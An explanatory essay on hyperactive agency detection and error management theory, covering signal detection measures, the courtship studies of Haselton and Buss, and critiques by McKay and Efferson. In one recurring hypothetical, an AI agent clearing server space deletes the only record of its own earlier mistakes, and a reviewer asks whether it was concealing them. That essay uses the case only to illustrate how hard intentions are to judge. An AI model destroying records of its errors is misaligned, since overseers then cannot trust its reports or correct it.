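# Hyperactive agency detection and error management as explanations of over-attribution

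## The claim and the ideas needed to assess it

Over-attribution means crediting things with agency, intentions or goals they do not have, more often than the evidence warrants. People do this with cars, storms and computer programs. One evolutionary explanation holds that natural selection gave humans a readiness to see agents (things that act towards their own goals, such as animals or people) on slight evidence. Scholars in the cognitive science of religion, a field that traces religious belief to ordinary mental processes, call the supposed mechanism the hyperactive agency detection device (HADD) and use it to explain why people everywhere believe in gods and spirits. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, argue that no evidence for it has emerged in almost thirty years, although writers on religion still routinely cite it.

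A walker on a path through tall grass hears a rustle a few metres away. It could be the wind or an animal, and the walker cannot tell which from the sound alone. The walker stops and steps back.

In an imagined case, a reviewer is reading the log of an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer. ("Agent" is the industry's word, and leaves open whether such a program has goals of its own.) The program's task was to free up space on a server, and it deleted a large batch of old files, including the only record of mistakes it had made earlier that day. The reviewer wonders whether it was trying to hide its mistakes, but it may just have removed every file above a certain size.

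In its simplest form, the evolutionary claim is that human minds came to lean towards seeing agents because false alarms did less harm than misses. A walker who ran from the wind wasted a little energy, while one who ignored a predator could die. The general principle is error management theory, which Haselton and Nettle (2006) apply to a wide range of human biases in *The Paranoid Optimist*. According to the theory, when people must judge under uncertainty and one kind of error did more harm over evolutionary history, selection favours a bias towards the less harmful error. Haselton and Nettle count someone as holding a belief if he behaves or reasons as though it were true, consciously or not. By that definition, a walker who flinches has adopted the belief that something is there, whatever he says a second later.

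The reviewer and the walker are judging different things, so their shared ancestry doesn't show that the reviewer, too, will lean towards seeing a schemer in the log.

### Presence, intention and goal

The walker wants to know whether an agent is there. People also judge whether an event was intentional and which goal an agent was pursuing. Discussions of over-attribution often fail to separate these judgements because people make them together in daily life. For example, someone who hears a noise downstairs may immediately think that a burglar has come to steal the silver.

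But mistakes in detecting agents and mistakes in attributing mental states can occur separately. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie, whose *Faces in the Clouds* (1993) is the best-known statement of the view that religion consists in seeing the world as humanlike, describes walking under an umbrella in a downpour when a horizontal shower struck his legs. He was indignant at the unfairness of it, then noticed a lawn sprinkler. For a moment he had held the weather to a standard that makes sense only for someone who can choose, though he had not mistaken any shape or sound for a person. The reverse is just as common. Someone who sees a dog running towards him has no doubt that an agent is present, but may be wrong about whether it wants to bite or play.

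The research literature makes similar distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Approaches to Religion* lists agency detection separately from theory of mind (working out what an agent thinks or feels) and from the tendencies to see births, deaths and disasters as happening for a reason and to explain nature by purposes. Willard and Russell-Wilks point out that mistakenly seeing a human form and mistakenly seeing a human mind are different processes, even if related. Small children know that a doll is not alive, however human it looks, and adults readily attribute something like human agency to the weather, which has none of an agent's physical features.

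So evidence for a bias in one of these judgements is not evidence for a bias in the others. If volunteers report seeing figures in random dots, that is evidence about how they judge whether an agent is present, but not about whether they would mistake an accident for a deliberate act. A person could easily be slow to report a figure in the dark and quick to read a colleague's late reply as a snub.

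The error management argument does not transfer automatically either. An ancestor who fled from the wind lost a little energy, but one who mistook a friend's accident for an attack might have lost the friend. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, used the same reasoning to predict that men over-infer women's sexual interest and that women under-infer men's interest in commitment. Both are judgements about another person's intentions, but the theory predicts opposite biases because missing real interest is the worse error in the first case and seeing interest that isn't there is the worse error in the second.

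The walker's question of whether something is there hardly arises in the reviewer's case, since everyone agrees that the program ran and deleted the files. It is still unclear whether it deleted the error record on purpose and, if so, why. A theory about how people react to rustling grass needs further argument before it can help answer those questions.

### Four outcomes and two numbers

A yes-or-no judgement can turn out in four ways. Signal detection theory, which radar researchers developed in the early 1950s and psychologists soon adopted, gives these outcomes standard names. The table applies them to the reviewer's question of whether the program deleted the record to hide its mistakes.

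| Outcome | The walker | The reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | An animal is there, and the walker reacts | The program was hiding its mistakes, and the reviewer says so |
| Miss | An animal is there, and the walker carries on | The program was hiding its mistakes, and the reviewer passes the log |
| False alarm | Only wind, and the walker reacts | The program was only clearing space, and the reviewer reports concealment |
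| Correct rejection | Only wind, and the walker carries on | The program was only clearing space, and the reviewer passes the log |

Errors are unavoidable as long as wind and animals sometimes sound alike. Becoming more or less suspicious can't reduce both kinds of error at once because, as Haselton and Buss note, making one less likely makes the other more likely. A more suspicious listener detects more animals but also runs from the wind more often.

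To describe an observer, then, one needs a measure of how well he tells signal from noise and a separate measure of which way he leans when in doubt. Signal detection theory calls the first sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), and the lean the criterion, written c. Both come from the hit rate (the share of signal cases in which he says yes) and the false-alarm rate (the share of noise cases in which he says yes):

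d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has a proportion p of the area to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas can be derived by placing sounds on a scale of how animal-like they are. Wind sounds form a bell curve on this scale, and animal sounds form a second curve of the same width, further up. The listener says yes to any sound above some cut-off. Measured in standard deviations, the middle of the wind curve is at 0, the middle of the animal curve is at d′ and the cut-off is at k. The false-alarm rate is the part of the wind curve above k, so z(false alarms) = −k. The hit rate is the part of the animal curve above k, so z(hits) = d′ − k. Subtracting the first from the second gives d′, the distance between the curves.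 Averaging the two and reversing the sign gives c = k − d′/2, which is how far the cut-off lies from the point midway between the curves. The listener leans towards saying yes if c is negative and towards saying no if it is positive, and at c = 0 he misses animals at the same rate as he raises false alarms.

*Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* (Anderson, 2015) describes an invented experiment based on the claim by some parapsychologists that spirit voices are audible in radio noise. A spiritualist and a sceptic each listen to 100 five-second clips, half with a very faint voice and half with noise alone. The spiritualist reports a voice in 92% of the clips that contain one and in 48% of those that do not. The sceptic reports a voice in 58% and 9% respectively. Since z(0.92) is 1.405 and z(0.48) is −0.050, the spiritualist's d′ is 1.405 + 0.050, or about 1.46, and his c is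 −½(1.405 − 0.050), or about −0.68.

The sceptic is very slightly the better listener, although the spiritualist has far more hits. Nearly the whole difference between them is in response bias, meaning how readily each says he heard something. Reporting only the hits would therefore make the spiritualist look gifted.

Now add a listener with poor hearing, who says yes to 52% of the clips with a voice and 48% of those without.

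| Listener | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiritualist | 92% | 48% | 1.46 | −0.68 |
| Sceptic | 58% | 9% | 1.54 | +0.57 |
| Poor hearing | 52% | 48% | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The listener with poor hearing hears voices in empty noise just as often as the spiritualist, but he has no bias toward hearing them. He is close to guessing, so he is wrong about half of the empty clips. This matters for the evolutionary claim because much of the evidence offered for it is a list of false alarms, such as faces in clouds or footsteps in an empty house. A strong bias would produce a long list of these, but so would bad light and a noisy house in someone with no bias.

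The share of wrong reports also depends on the base rate, meaning how often the signal is present among all the cases judged. If the sceptic hears 1,000 clips of which only 100 contain a voice, then at the same rates he reports 58 of the real voices and 81 that are not there. Well over half of his reports are wrong, although he leans firmly towards saying no. When a signal is rare, most reports of it can be mistaken without any bias towards reporting it. Most rustles in the woods are presumably wind, so it is weak evidence of hyperactive agency detection that people there are usually wrong when they think they hear an animal.

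Changes in detection over time call for the same caution. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) discusses why people who watch for rare targets detect fewer of them as time passes, a problem that anyone reading hundreds of ordinary logs would face. Falling sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms, while growing reluctance to say yes lowers both. A researcher who records only hits cannot tell these causes apart. Recording false alarms hardly helps if they start near zero, because they have little room to fall.

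Rates of exactly 0 or 1 also make the calculation unusable, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. The usual remedy is a small correction. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of how mental imagery affects detection, adds half a count to the relevant cell whenever a participant has a perfect hit rate or no false alarms.

A well-measured negative c is not enough to establish the evolutionary claim. Skinner and Giesbrecht note that researchers shift people's criteria by changing how common the targets are, what the instructions say and which answers earn a reward. So a lean towards yes in one experiment may come from how that experiment was set up. It would be better to test whether the lean is stronger for agents than for other targets that are equally hard to make out, under the same instructions. This would isolate an effect specific to agents, but it could not show whether the lean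 was inherited or learned.

All of this assumes that somebody knows the right answers. In a laboratory test of presence, the experimenter knows them because the experimenter put the voices into the clips. Intentions are much harder to establish. Haselton and Buss note that researchers cannot measure intentions directly, as a thermometer measures temperature. They must rely on what people say about their own intentions or on what others in a good position to judge say about them, and either may be skewed. The reviewer's log raises the same problem. Without independent evidence of why the program deleted the record, nobody can score the reviewer's verdict as a hit or a false alarm, or compute d′ or c.

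### Where the idea came from

In 1871 Charles Darwin described how his dog barked at something that moved without any apparent cause, as if a mysterious agent were present. Guthrie first sketched the modern argument in a 1980 article, "A Cognitive Theory of Religion", where he already reasoned that treating the world as humanlike is a good bet. In 2000 the psychologist Justin Barrett proposed the hyperactive agent detection device (HADD) in *Exploring the natural foundations of religion*. The same year, Haselton and Buss published error management theory in an article about how men and women read each other's intentions. Defenders of HADD have since used that theory to argue that a mind that saw too many agents would have survived better than one that saw too few.

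## How unequal costs of error make a bias worthwhile

When the walker hears a rustle, he can step back or walk on. If he steps back and it was only the wind, the cost of the false alarm, C_FA, is lost time and energy. If he walks on and it was an animal, the cost of the miss is C_M. Each cost measures how much worse he fares than if he had chosen correctly in the same situation, so it includes any benefit he forgoes. Unequal benefits can therefore favour a bias just as unequal costs can, as Haselton and Buss point out.

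Suppose the sound leaves him with a probability P that an animal is there. Stepping back is a mistake only if there is no animal, so its average cost over many such rustles is (1 − P) × C_FA. Walking on is a mistake only if there is one, so its average cost is P × C_M. Stepping back is cheaper when

(1 − P) × C_FA < P × C_M,

which rearranges to

P > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M).

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half, and he should act on whichever possibility is more likely. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. He should then step back from a sound he thinks is 98% likely to be the wind.

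Even a modest difference in costs moves the threshold a long way. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, model people who usually, but not always, choose the option with the lower expected cost. In the case they plot, a person has to take the safe option at least nine times in ten. By their formula, the person must believe the danger is about 87% likely to do this when the two errors cost the same, but only 29% likely when a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, and 8% likely when it costs twenty times as much.

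### From a probability to a cut-off

The probability P depends on the sound and on p, the base rate of animals among all rustles. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines them. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

P/(1 − P) = [p/(1 − p)] × L.

L is the likelihood ratio: how often an animal would make a sound like this one, divided by how often the wind would. The rule for acting, written in odds, is P/(1 − P) > C_FA/C_M. Putting the two together gives the rule in terms of the evidence alone. The walker should step back when L exceeds

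β* = [(1 − p)/p] × [C_FA/C_M].

Haselton and Nettle use a more general form of this threshold, which they take from David Green and John Swets's 1966 book on signal detection.

The threshold β* fixes the best criterion c. On the scale of animal-like sounds, where the wind and animal curves centre on 0 and d′, the height of the wind curve at a point x is proportional to exp(−x²/2), and the height of the animal curve to exp(−(x − d′)²/2). Dividing the second by the first gives L, and taking logarithms gives

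ln L = d′x − d′²/2 = d′ × (x − d′/2).

At the cut-off k, the term in brackets is k − d′/2, which is the criterion c. So the best criterion is

c = ln β*/d′.

A threshold below 1 has a negative logarithm, so the walker leans towards saying yes. The logarithm is divided by d′, so the better he can hear the difference between wind and animals, the less he needs to lean.

### The walker's numbers

Suppose animals make one rustle in ten, a miss costs 100 and a false alarm 1, and d′ is 1.5, about the sensitivity of the spiritualist and the sceptic listening for voices. These values are invented to show how the parts interact. The threshold β* is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, its logarithm is −2.41, and c is about −1.6. The cut-off then lies below the middle of the wind curve, so even a typical gust makes him step back. He reacts to about 99% of the animals and 80% of the gusts.

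A walker trying to make as few mistakes as possible would treat both errors as equally bad. His β* would be 9 and his c about +1.5, so he would react to 24% of the animals and 1% of the gusts.

| Walker | c | Hits | False alarms | Mistakes per 1,000 rustles | Cost per rustle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always steps back | n/a | 100% | 100% | 900 | 0.90 |
| Minimises cost | −1.61 | 99% | 80% | 724 | 0.82 |
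| Has no lean | 0.00 | 77% | 23% | 227 | 2.47 |
| Minimises mistakes | +1.46 | 24% | 1% | 88 | 7.64 |
| Never steps back | n/a | 0% | 0% | 100 | 10.00 |

The walker who minimises cost makes about eight times as many mistakes as the one who minimises mistakes, but his total cost is about a ninth as high. Nearly all his mistakes are low-cost false alarms. In a thousand rustles he misses about one animal, while the other walker misses 76.

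But he does barely better than someone who steps back from every rustle, because the evidence is so poor and misses are so harmful. Listening reduces his average loss by only 0.08 per rustle. If his d′ were 3 instead of 1.5, he would need a c of only −0.8, his false alarms would fall to 24%, and his average loss would be 0.33 per rustle. So if selection could improve hearing as well as shift the criterion, it would probably favor both.

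The direction of the lean also depends on the base rate. If animals made only one rustle in a thousand, and a miss were still 100 times as bad as a false alarm, β* would be about 10 and the best c about +1.5. The walker who minimises cost would then ignore nearly four animals out of five. With these costs, the lean changes sign when animals make one rustle in 101. Haselton and Nettle make the same point about snakes: where they are rare and not very dangerous, the best threshold is above 1 and the bias runs against seeing them. The costs alone therefore don't show that a bias towards seeing agents would be worthwhile.

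Haselton and Nettle's snake example shows how easy it is to overlook the base rate, even with the formula at hand. They imagine a world with nine sticks to every snake. When missing a snake costs ten times as much as a needless retreat, their best threshold is 0.82, a slight lean towards seeing snakes. When it costs fifty times as much, they write, one should believe in the snake even though its absence is more than five times as likely, given the evidence. That figure leaves out the base rate, because it measures only how strongly the evidence favours a stick. With nine sticks to every snake, the object is about fifty times as likely to be a stick. Stepping back is still worthwhile at that point, but only just.

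### From smoke alarms to ancestors

Engineers have long built devices on this principle. In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) give the example of a smoke alarm that goes off when someone burns toast. Smoke from toast and from a real fire can affect the sensor in the same way, so the alarm must be very sensitive to catch every fire. Given the harm fires do, the makers have set it about right, even if the owner finds it too sensitive. Haselton and Buss give scientific testing as an example of the opposite bias. Scientists usually think it worse to report an effect that isn't real than to miss one that is, so they demand strong evidence before reporting any effect.

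In 2001 the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse applied the same reasoning to the body and called it the smoke detector principle. Coughs, allergic reactions and anxiety often occur when nothing threatens the body. Haselton and Nettle, citing his work, report that drugs that dampen these defences usually do patients little harm. One would expect this if most coughs are false alarms and a few are vital.

Error management theory moves from what a sensible designer would do to what natural selection did. It claims that individuals whose thresholds happened to lie nearer the best one left more descendants, so the thresholds of the whole population shifted towards it over many generations without any calculation. Mistakes matter through their effect on reproductive success, so one that feels trivial may count for a lot and one that feels serious may count for little. Haselton and Buss, whose 2000 paper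 was on courtship, credit their colleague Todd DeKay with the first insight. In 2006, Haselton and Nettle supplied the mathematics and extended the theory to perception, judgements of other people and people's views of themselves.

In one of their examples, the psychologist John Neuhoff moved loudspeakers on cables and found that listeners judged a sound growing louder to be approaching faster than a matched fading sound was receding. They also judged it to be closer than a fading sound at the same distance. Something growing louder is usually coming nearer, and it is better to be ready for it too early than too late.

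In 2013, Johnson and colleagues listed 17 works that rely on the same logic, from Pascal's 1669 argument for betting on God to models of overconfidence, and noted that few of them cite each other. They thought it practically impossible that two kinds of error ever had exactly equal costs over evolutionary history, so they expected biases nearly everywhere and suggested that most known psychological biases, perhaps all of them, fit the theory. The independent discoveries are good evidence that the mathematics is sound, but the wide fit is weaker evidence for the evolutionary claim, because once a bias is known, one can usually think of a reason why the opposite error might have been worse. Correctly predicting a bias that nobody has yet reported would be stronger evidence.

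### A test case in courtship

Researchers already knew that men rate women's sexual interest higher than women do, and had explained it by upbringing, the media or men's assumption that women feel as men do. Haselton and Buss objected that these explanations came after the fact. Their own theory also made a new prediction, that women would underestimate men's commitment. A woman who wrongly trusted a man might have had to raise a child alone, while one who wrongly doubted a sincere man might only have had to put up with more courtship.

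Haselton and Buss measured men's intention to commit by what men said about themselves and what men said about other men. They expected people to make themselves look better and their rivals look worse, so the truth should lie between the two. They therefore counted women as mistaken only if their ratings fell outside that range.

Their first study asked 217 undergraduates how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, with statements such as that men tend to be afraid of long-term commitments. On average, women rated men's reluctance to commit at 4.52, and men rated other men's at 3.96. Men's and women's ratings of women's reluctance did not reliably differ. But the wording may have led people towards an answer, and questions about men always came first. So the second study, with 289 undergraduates and a scale from −3 to +3, used more neutral questions, varied their order and added self-ratings.

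| What they rated | Ratings by the opposite sex | Ratings by the same sex | Self-ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's commitment | −1.27 | −0.99 | 0.55 |
| Women's sexual interest | 0.12 | −0.34 | −1.69 |
| Women's commitment | 1.29 | 1.17 | 2.04 |
| Men's sexual interest | 1.01 | 1.29 | 0.54 |

Women rated men's commitment below both benchmarks, and men rated women's sexual interest above both. These are the two errors the theory predicts. Where it predicted no error, the ratings by the opposite sex fell between the benchmarks.

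This result is better than an explanation after the fact, but it doesn't show how large the errors are. Women's ratings of men's commitment are only 0.28 below men's ratings of other men, while men's ratings of themselves and of other men differ by 1.54. The finding also depends on the assumption that men's true commitment lies between those two ratings. If men exaggerate other men's commitment as well as their own, women may be judging it correctly.

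Haselton and Buss also predicted that men would not overestimate their sisters' sexual interest, because men had no reproductive opportunity to lose with a sister. Men did rate their sisters lower than women in general on the same questions (−1.03 against 0.02). But women rated their brothers at −0.50 and other men at 1.37, a bigger drop that Haselton and Buss had not predicted. A general reluctance to think of one's siblings in sexual terms would lower both ratings, without any mechanism specific to men. Haselton and Buss found no sign that the number of years siblings had lived together explained the differences.

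*The Misperception of Sexual Interest* later used real partners instead of imaginary ones. Men and women had a series of short conversations and rated each person they had just talked to, so the researchers could compare each man's estimate of a woman's interest with her own report. This comparison is much more direct, though it still assumes her report is accurate.

### Caution without false belief

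Even if all these errors are real and of the less harmful kind, McKay and Efferson argue that most of the theory's claims about them would follow without any distortion of belief. They count behaviour as biased if one kind of error is more frequent than the other, and belief as biased if it departs systematically from what Bayes' rule would give on the same evidence. The walker who steps back from 80% of gusts certainly has a behavioural bias, but the table of his hits and false alarms can't show whether his belief is biased.

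Their example is the actor George Clooney in a singles bar. Suppose that missing a willing partner is so much worse than a slap in the face that he should approach any woman who is at least 1% likely to welcome him. Suppose also that 2% of women would welcome him, and that he knows this. He will approach every woman he meets and be slapped 98% of the time. He will seem absurdly vain to an onlooker, even though his belief about his chances is accurate.

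The derivation at the beginning also took the walker's P as given and put the costs entirely into the threshold. A walker whose P is perfectly accurate can follow the rule, and will step back from sounds that he correctly thinks are almost certainly the wind. Coughing is an even clearer example. People cough too often because an unnecessary cough does much less harm than an infection, and this explanation doesn't require any error in detecting what is in the throat.

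The two possibilities are hard to tell apart, as two hypothetical walkers show. One estimates the odds correctly and steps back whenever the chance of an animal exceeds 1/101. The other steps back only when he thinks an animal is more likely than not, but he overestimates the odds by a factor of 100. They step back from exactly the same rustles, so they make the same 724 mistakes in a thousand, at the same cost. But when they step back, the first knows that the rustle is usually the wind, while the second thinks it is probably an animal.

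Only the second man over-attributes agency, because he believes the wind is an animal. A person who steps back "just in case" does not believe this. The distinction matters for any explanation of why people believe in agents that aren't there. Haselton and Nettle blur it by defining belief through behaviour, so that both walkers count as having the same belief. McKay and Efferson reply that the theory then adds little that is new, because it reduces to expected utility theory, the much older account in which people choose the action with the best average payoff.

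McKay and Efferson use a model to show that many different beliefs could lie behind the same cautious act. A person might think that the dangerous state of the world is likely, that this is the kind of situation in which one error is worse than the other, or that the worse error is very much worse. Strengthening any of these beliefs makes him more cautious, and so do endless combinations in which one grows stronger while another weakens. Someone who observes only the caution therefore cannot tell which beliefs produced it, and the walker's overestimate of the odds is just one possible explanation.

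There is also a positive reason to expect selection to favour accurate beliefs. Haselton and Nettle are right that it is better to expect the source of an approaching sound too early than too late. But McKay and Efferson point out that it is better still to estimate its arrival time correctly and then allow a margin when deciding how soon to move. A distorted estimate helps only someone who can't allow for the margin separately. If the walker both overestimated the odds tenfold and used the cautious threshold, he would step back from 99% of gusts, and his average loss per rustle would be 0.89 instead of 0.82.

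A false belief also affects other decisions, where errors may have different consequences. The walker who believes the woods are full of animals may stop gathering food there, or warn his companions so often that they ignore him. McKay and Efferson make a similar argument about a man who thinks every woman wants him. He misses no opportunities, but his fruitless pursuits will probably harm other parts of his life.

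McKay and Efferson conclude that error management theory needs an assumption its proponents had not stated. Something must prevent the mind from forming accurate beliefs and then acting on them with suitable caution. If such a constraint exists, beliefs that err in the less harmful direction may be better than beliefs that err at random or in the more harmful direction. They suggest that the brain circuitry needed for accurate inference in every domain might require too many resources. Another possibility is that one general-purpose system does many jobs, so improving it at one makes it worse at others. But they note that this is hard to reconcile with evolutionary psychology, whose proponents usually hold that the mind consists of many specialised systems. If those systems are independent, selection could correct each one without affecting the rest.

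*The evolution of misbelief* (McKay and Dennett, 2009) had already asked more generally whether evolution ever favours false beliefs for their own sake. To count, a candidate had to be a real belief, not a policy of acting carefully without commitment to what is true. Of the cases McKay and Dennett considered, only positive illusions qualified, such as people's inflated views of their own abilities and prospects. Some commentators thought even these might be policies of action rather than beliefs.

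### How defenders reply

According to *Evolving beliefs*, McKay and Dennett's reply to their commentators, Haselton and Buss and the political scientist Dominic Johnson argued that false beliefs may produce useful behaviour more effectively than cautious policies do. Johnson, Haselton and colleagues later developed the argument. They accept that someone who knew the probabilities and costs could manage errors by cautious action alone, but argue that real creatures cannot.

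An animal rarely learns how often it made mistakes, let alone how much they reduced its number of offspring. Even if it had this information, combining it for each decision would take effort and introduce new errors. A built-in bias avoids the calculation. It may also be faster and use fewer resources, or be easier to evolve from existing brain structures. Selection also proceeds by small steps, each of which must be at least as good as the last. If an accurate mind with a careful decision rule could evolve only through generations of less successful individuals, selection could not produce it and might instead produce a bias that was good but not optimal.

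Some of these reasons why a constraint might exist fit the walker well, since he has only a fraction of a second to react and no statistics to go on. But the need for speed seems to favour a reflex at least as much as a belief, because a flinch is over before he has formed an opinion. Johnson and colleagues also don't measure any of these constraints. To show that people fall short of the ideal, they quote Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's conclusion that man "is not Bayesian at all". This is evidence against the assumption that beliefs are accurate by default, but it doesn't show that the inaccuracies lie in the direction that unequal costs would favour.

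Some of the models they list support the opposing view. Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko showed in 2009 that selection can favour animals that treat harmless noises as signs of a predator, as long as an occasional correct response brings a large benefit. They deliberately assumed nothing about what the animal believes, so, as Johnson and colleagues observe, the result holds even for bacteria. An argument that works for organisms without beliefs cannot by itself establish a bias in belief.

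Johnson and James Fowler's 2011 model makes a better case for the defenders. In it, individuals compete for a resource without knowing exactly how strong their opponents are, and those who overrate themselves do well if the prize is large enough compared with the cost of a fight. Overconfident individuals behave just as fully informed rational players would if they added a fixed allowance for risk to every decision, but they need much less information to do it. A false belief could therefore plausibly be useful as a substitute for knowledge, though the model leaves open whether human minds evolved this way.

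In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) think that existing accounts lack crucial elements. They write that biased beliefs can be optimal, but that gathering evidence about them is difficult because individuals experience them internally. They suggest that researchers may need to study how the constraints themselves evolved, along with the mechanisms that impose them. Otherwise, researchers are just adding constraints to the theory when they need them.

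Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, questions whether such biases are inherited. He accepts that people may inherit biases in the senses, such as hearing approaching sounds as nearer than they are, and in emotional reactions such as disgust. But when people judge something they can't directly perceive, such as whether a man is honest, Fox thinks they learn from experience and culture which mistake is worse and adjust how much evidence they demand. On his view, they inherit the ability to do this rather than a particular bias. He cites studies in which postmenopausal women and women strongly interested in a committed relationship did not doubt men's commitment in the way Haselton and Buss describe.

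That evidence fits Fox's account, but it isn't decisive. A woman past menopause no longer risks a pregnancy without support, so an inherited mechanism that took account of her situation would produce the same result. Fox accepts that, under the standard theory, experience can weaken an inherited bias. He also complains that nobody could refute the claim that people inherit biases in belief. His own account has a similar weakness, since one can usually find something in a person's life that could have taught them that one mistake was worse than the other.

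### Telling belief from caution

An experiment can separate biased belief from cautious action only if the two lead to different behaviour. The obvious way to make them differ is to remove the difference in costs. If participants earn the same for every correct answer and lose nothing for either kind of mistake, a person with accurate beliefs has no reason to favour either answer beyond what the base rate justifies.

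In 2009, Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett studied the "hot hand", people's tendency to expect streaks in random sequences. In their computer task, participants searched for things such as fruit and predicted after each result whether the next attempt would succeed. Every correct prediction earned the same. Participants expected successes to come in clumps, although the sequence was as random as coin tosses, and they kept expecting this throughout the task. Wilke and Barrett took this as a sign of an adaptation to foraging, since many natural foods grow in clumps.

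McKay and Efferson object that when a coin decides the outcome, every way of guessing does equally well, so a participant who knew the sequence was random could still have guessed in streaks because it cost him nothing. They propose telling participants beforehand that, for example, 50 successes and 50 failures will come in random order. If the first two results are successes, only 48 of the remaining 98 are, so anyone who reasons correctly will predict a failure. Someone who continues to bet on the streak loses money, which would be much better evidence of a false belief. Another possibility is to toss two coins in turn, one weighted towards heads and the other towards tails, so that the results tend to alternate.

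The same reasoning applies to listening for animals. Researchers could play sounds of which half come from animals, tell the listeners so, and pay equally for each correct answer. The best c is then 0. Listeners with a strongly negative c would earn less than they could, which a cautious but accurate listener would not do. It would help to ask for a probability as well, in case listeners say yes merely out of habit. The researchers could then make misses more expensive. Accurate listeners should say yes more often but report the same probabilities. If the probabilities rose too, the costs would seem to be affecting what people believe.

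By this standard, the courtship studies are more informative than a count of cautious acts, because participants rated what they thought about others and gained nothing by leaning one way. McKay and Efferson agree that such studies suggest biased beliefs. In the work that started this line of research, men and women watched the same conversation through one-way glass but disagreed about the woman's intentions. Both groups had the same evidence, so at least one of them seems to have been biased.

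McKay and Efferson caution that men and women may have come to the experiment with different experiences, and so with different starting assumptions that were each reasonable. Two people who apply Bayes' rule correctly can disagree for a while if their starting assumptions differ. They should converge if they see enough of the same evidence, so a longer experiment could show whether the difference is a bias that persists. McKay and Efferson acknowledge that Haselton and Buss offer good evidence against a related explanation based on upbringing.

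### What the argument needs

The case for an inherited bias towards the less harmful error depends on several conditions, all of which must hold. One is that the evidence is ambiguous. Haselton and Nettle say there is no scope for bias if the evidence could only have come from one state of the world. In the formula for c, the best bias likewise shrinks as d′ grows. A theory about rustles in tall grass therefore explains little about how people respond to an animal in plain view.

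The difference in costs must also have been stable for long enough for selection to act on it. Snakes are a good candidate. In experiments that Haselton and Nettle describe, people overestimated how often electric shocks followed pictures of snakes and spiders, but not pictures of flowers or damaged electrical outlets. Outlets are the more obvious source of shocks, but they are too recent for selection to have prepared people for them. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a bias that once helped may now do harm where the costs have changed.

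Whether a bias is worthwhile also depends on which error is worse, and by how much relative to the base rate. If one rustle in ten comes from an animal, the walker should lean towards seeing animals only if a miss does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. A miss that gets the walker eaten plausibly does. But false alarms are harmful too, because an animal that flees from 80% of gusts gets little to eat. Models of foraging under threat of predators give mixed results. Amos Bouskila and Daniel Blumstein found in 1992 that animals do best to overestimate the danger within a certain range, while Johnson and colleagues report that both the size and the direction of the best bias vary with circumstances.

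The harm done by each kind of error is even harder to guess for judgements about other people. Haselton and Nettle think that assuming hostility did people little harm when they dealt with members of other groups but a lot within their own group, where it could start a damaging quarrel. If so, the same cue should make someone suspicious of a stranger and charitable towards a neighbour.

Finally, a bias is worthwhile only if the creature can't adjust well to the situation it is in. Many animals, including people, do adjust. Johnson and colleagues mention small birds that take greater risks as evening approaches, because they need enough energy to survive the night. The psychologist Roderick Kramer asked business students what they would think if a fellow student failed to return an urgent call. First-year students were more likely than second-year students to conclude that the person didn't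 want to speak to them, and more likely still if the other student was in the second year. Newcomers have more reason to worry about what others think, so the threshold for suspecting a snub seems to change with the stakes.

A fixed bias is worthwhile only if this kind of adjustment is unreliable or too slow, because the wrong bias can cause large losses. Suppose the walker keeps the criterion of −1.6 that suited woods where one rustle in ten was an animal, and moves to woods where only one in a thousand is. He still steps back from 80% of gusts, and his average loss is 0.80 per rustle. Someone with the same hearing who adjusted his criterion to the new woods would lose an average of 0.09.

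## The hyperactive agency detection hypothesis, step by step

The unequal consequences of the two errors might explain why the walker steps back from the wind, but not why he and his grandchildren would believe in a forest spirit. Scholars who trace religion to hyperactive agency detection explain the belief with a chain of events. The walker meets an ambiguous cue, such as a rustle, and wrongly detects an agent. He credits the agent with a mind. When he finds nobody there, he concludes that it is an agent he can't see, and in time other people share his belief. If any of these steps fails, the rustle causes no more than a brief fright.

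### From a rustle to a spirit

According to Andersen (2017), in *Predictive coding in agency detection*, the main writers on the theory all expect people to make most mistakes about agents when what they see or hear could have several causes. For example, a walker might hear a rustle in the dark. The process stops at once if the walker gets a better look. But many gods never give such a cue. Willard and Russell-Wilks point out that supernatural agents often have no body, and that believers seldom imagine gods lurking in the bushes. A farmer who thinks a god has held back the rain hasn't mistaken any sight or sound for a person.

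The next step is the false detection, which defenders of the theory attribute to a fast process outside awareness. For the explanation to work, the walker must have the impression that something is there, because caution alone gives him no basis for a belief. Andersen notes that defenders have traditionally taken the agency detection device to cause conscious perceptions of agents, because these are the experiences that religious people report. A bias that appeared only in people's reflexes could therefore be real but add little to this explanation.

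Even a vivid impression rarely lasts, because people check. Someone who thinks he hears a burglar at the window can get up and find a branch. Andersen argues that a false detection is most likely to survive when the person can't check, doesn't want to, or expects the agent to appear only for a moment. He thinks this is why ghosts are nearly always said to appear at night or in dim light. If so, the false detection survives largely because the tradition about ghosts gives the listener a reason to keep believing after he has looked and found nothing.

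The walker must also attribute a mind to what he detected. Detecting an animal doesn't require this, since someone who hears a snake needs to know where it is, not what it believes. But ghosts and gods are thought to have wishes and grudges. In a 2017 commentary on Andersen's article, Willard doubts that people attribute full minds to most of the things they perceive as agents, and she describes reasoning about a mind as slow and effortful. If she is right, something else would have to lead the walker from a false detection to a being with opinions about him.

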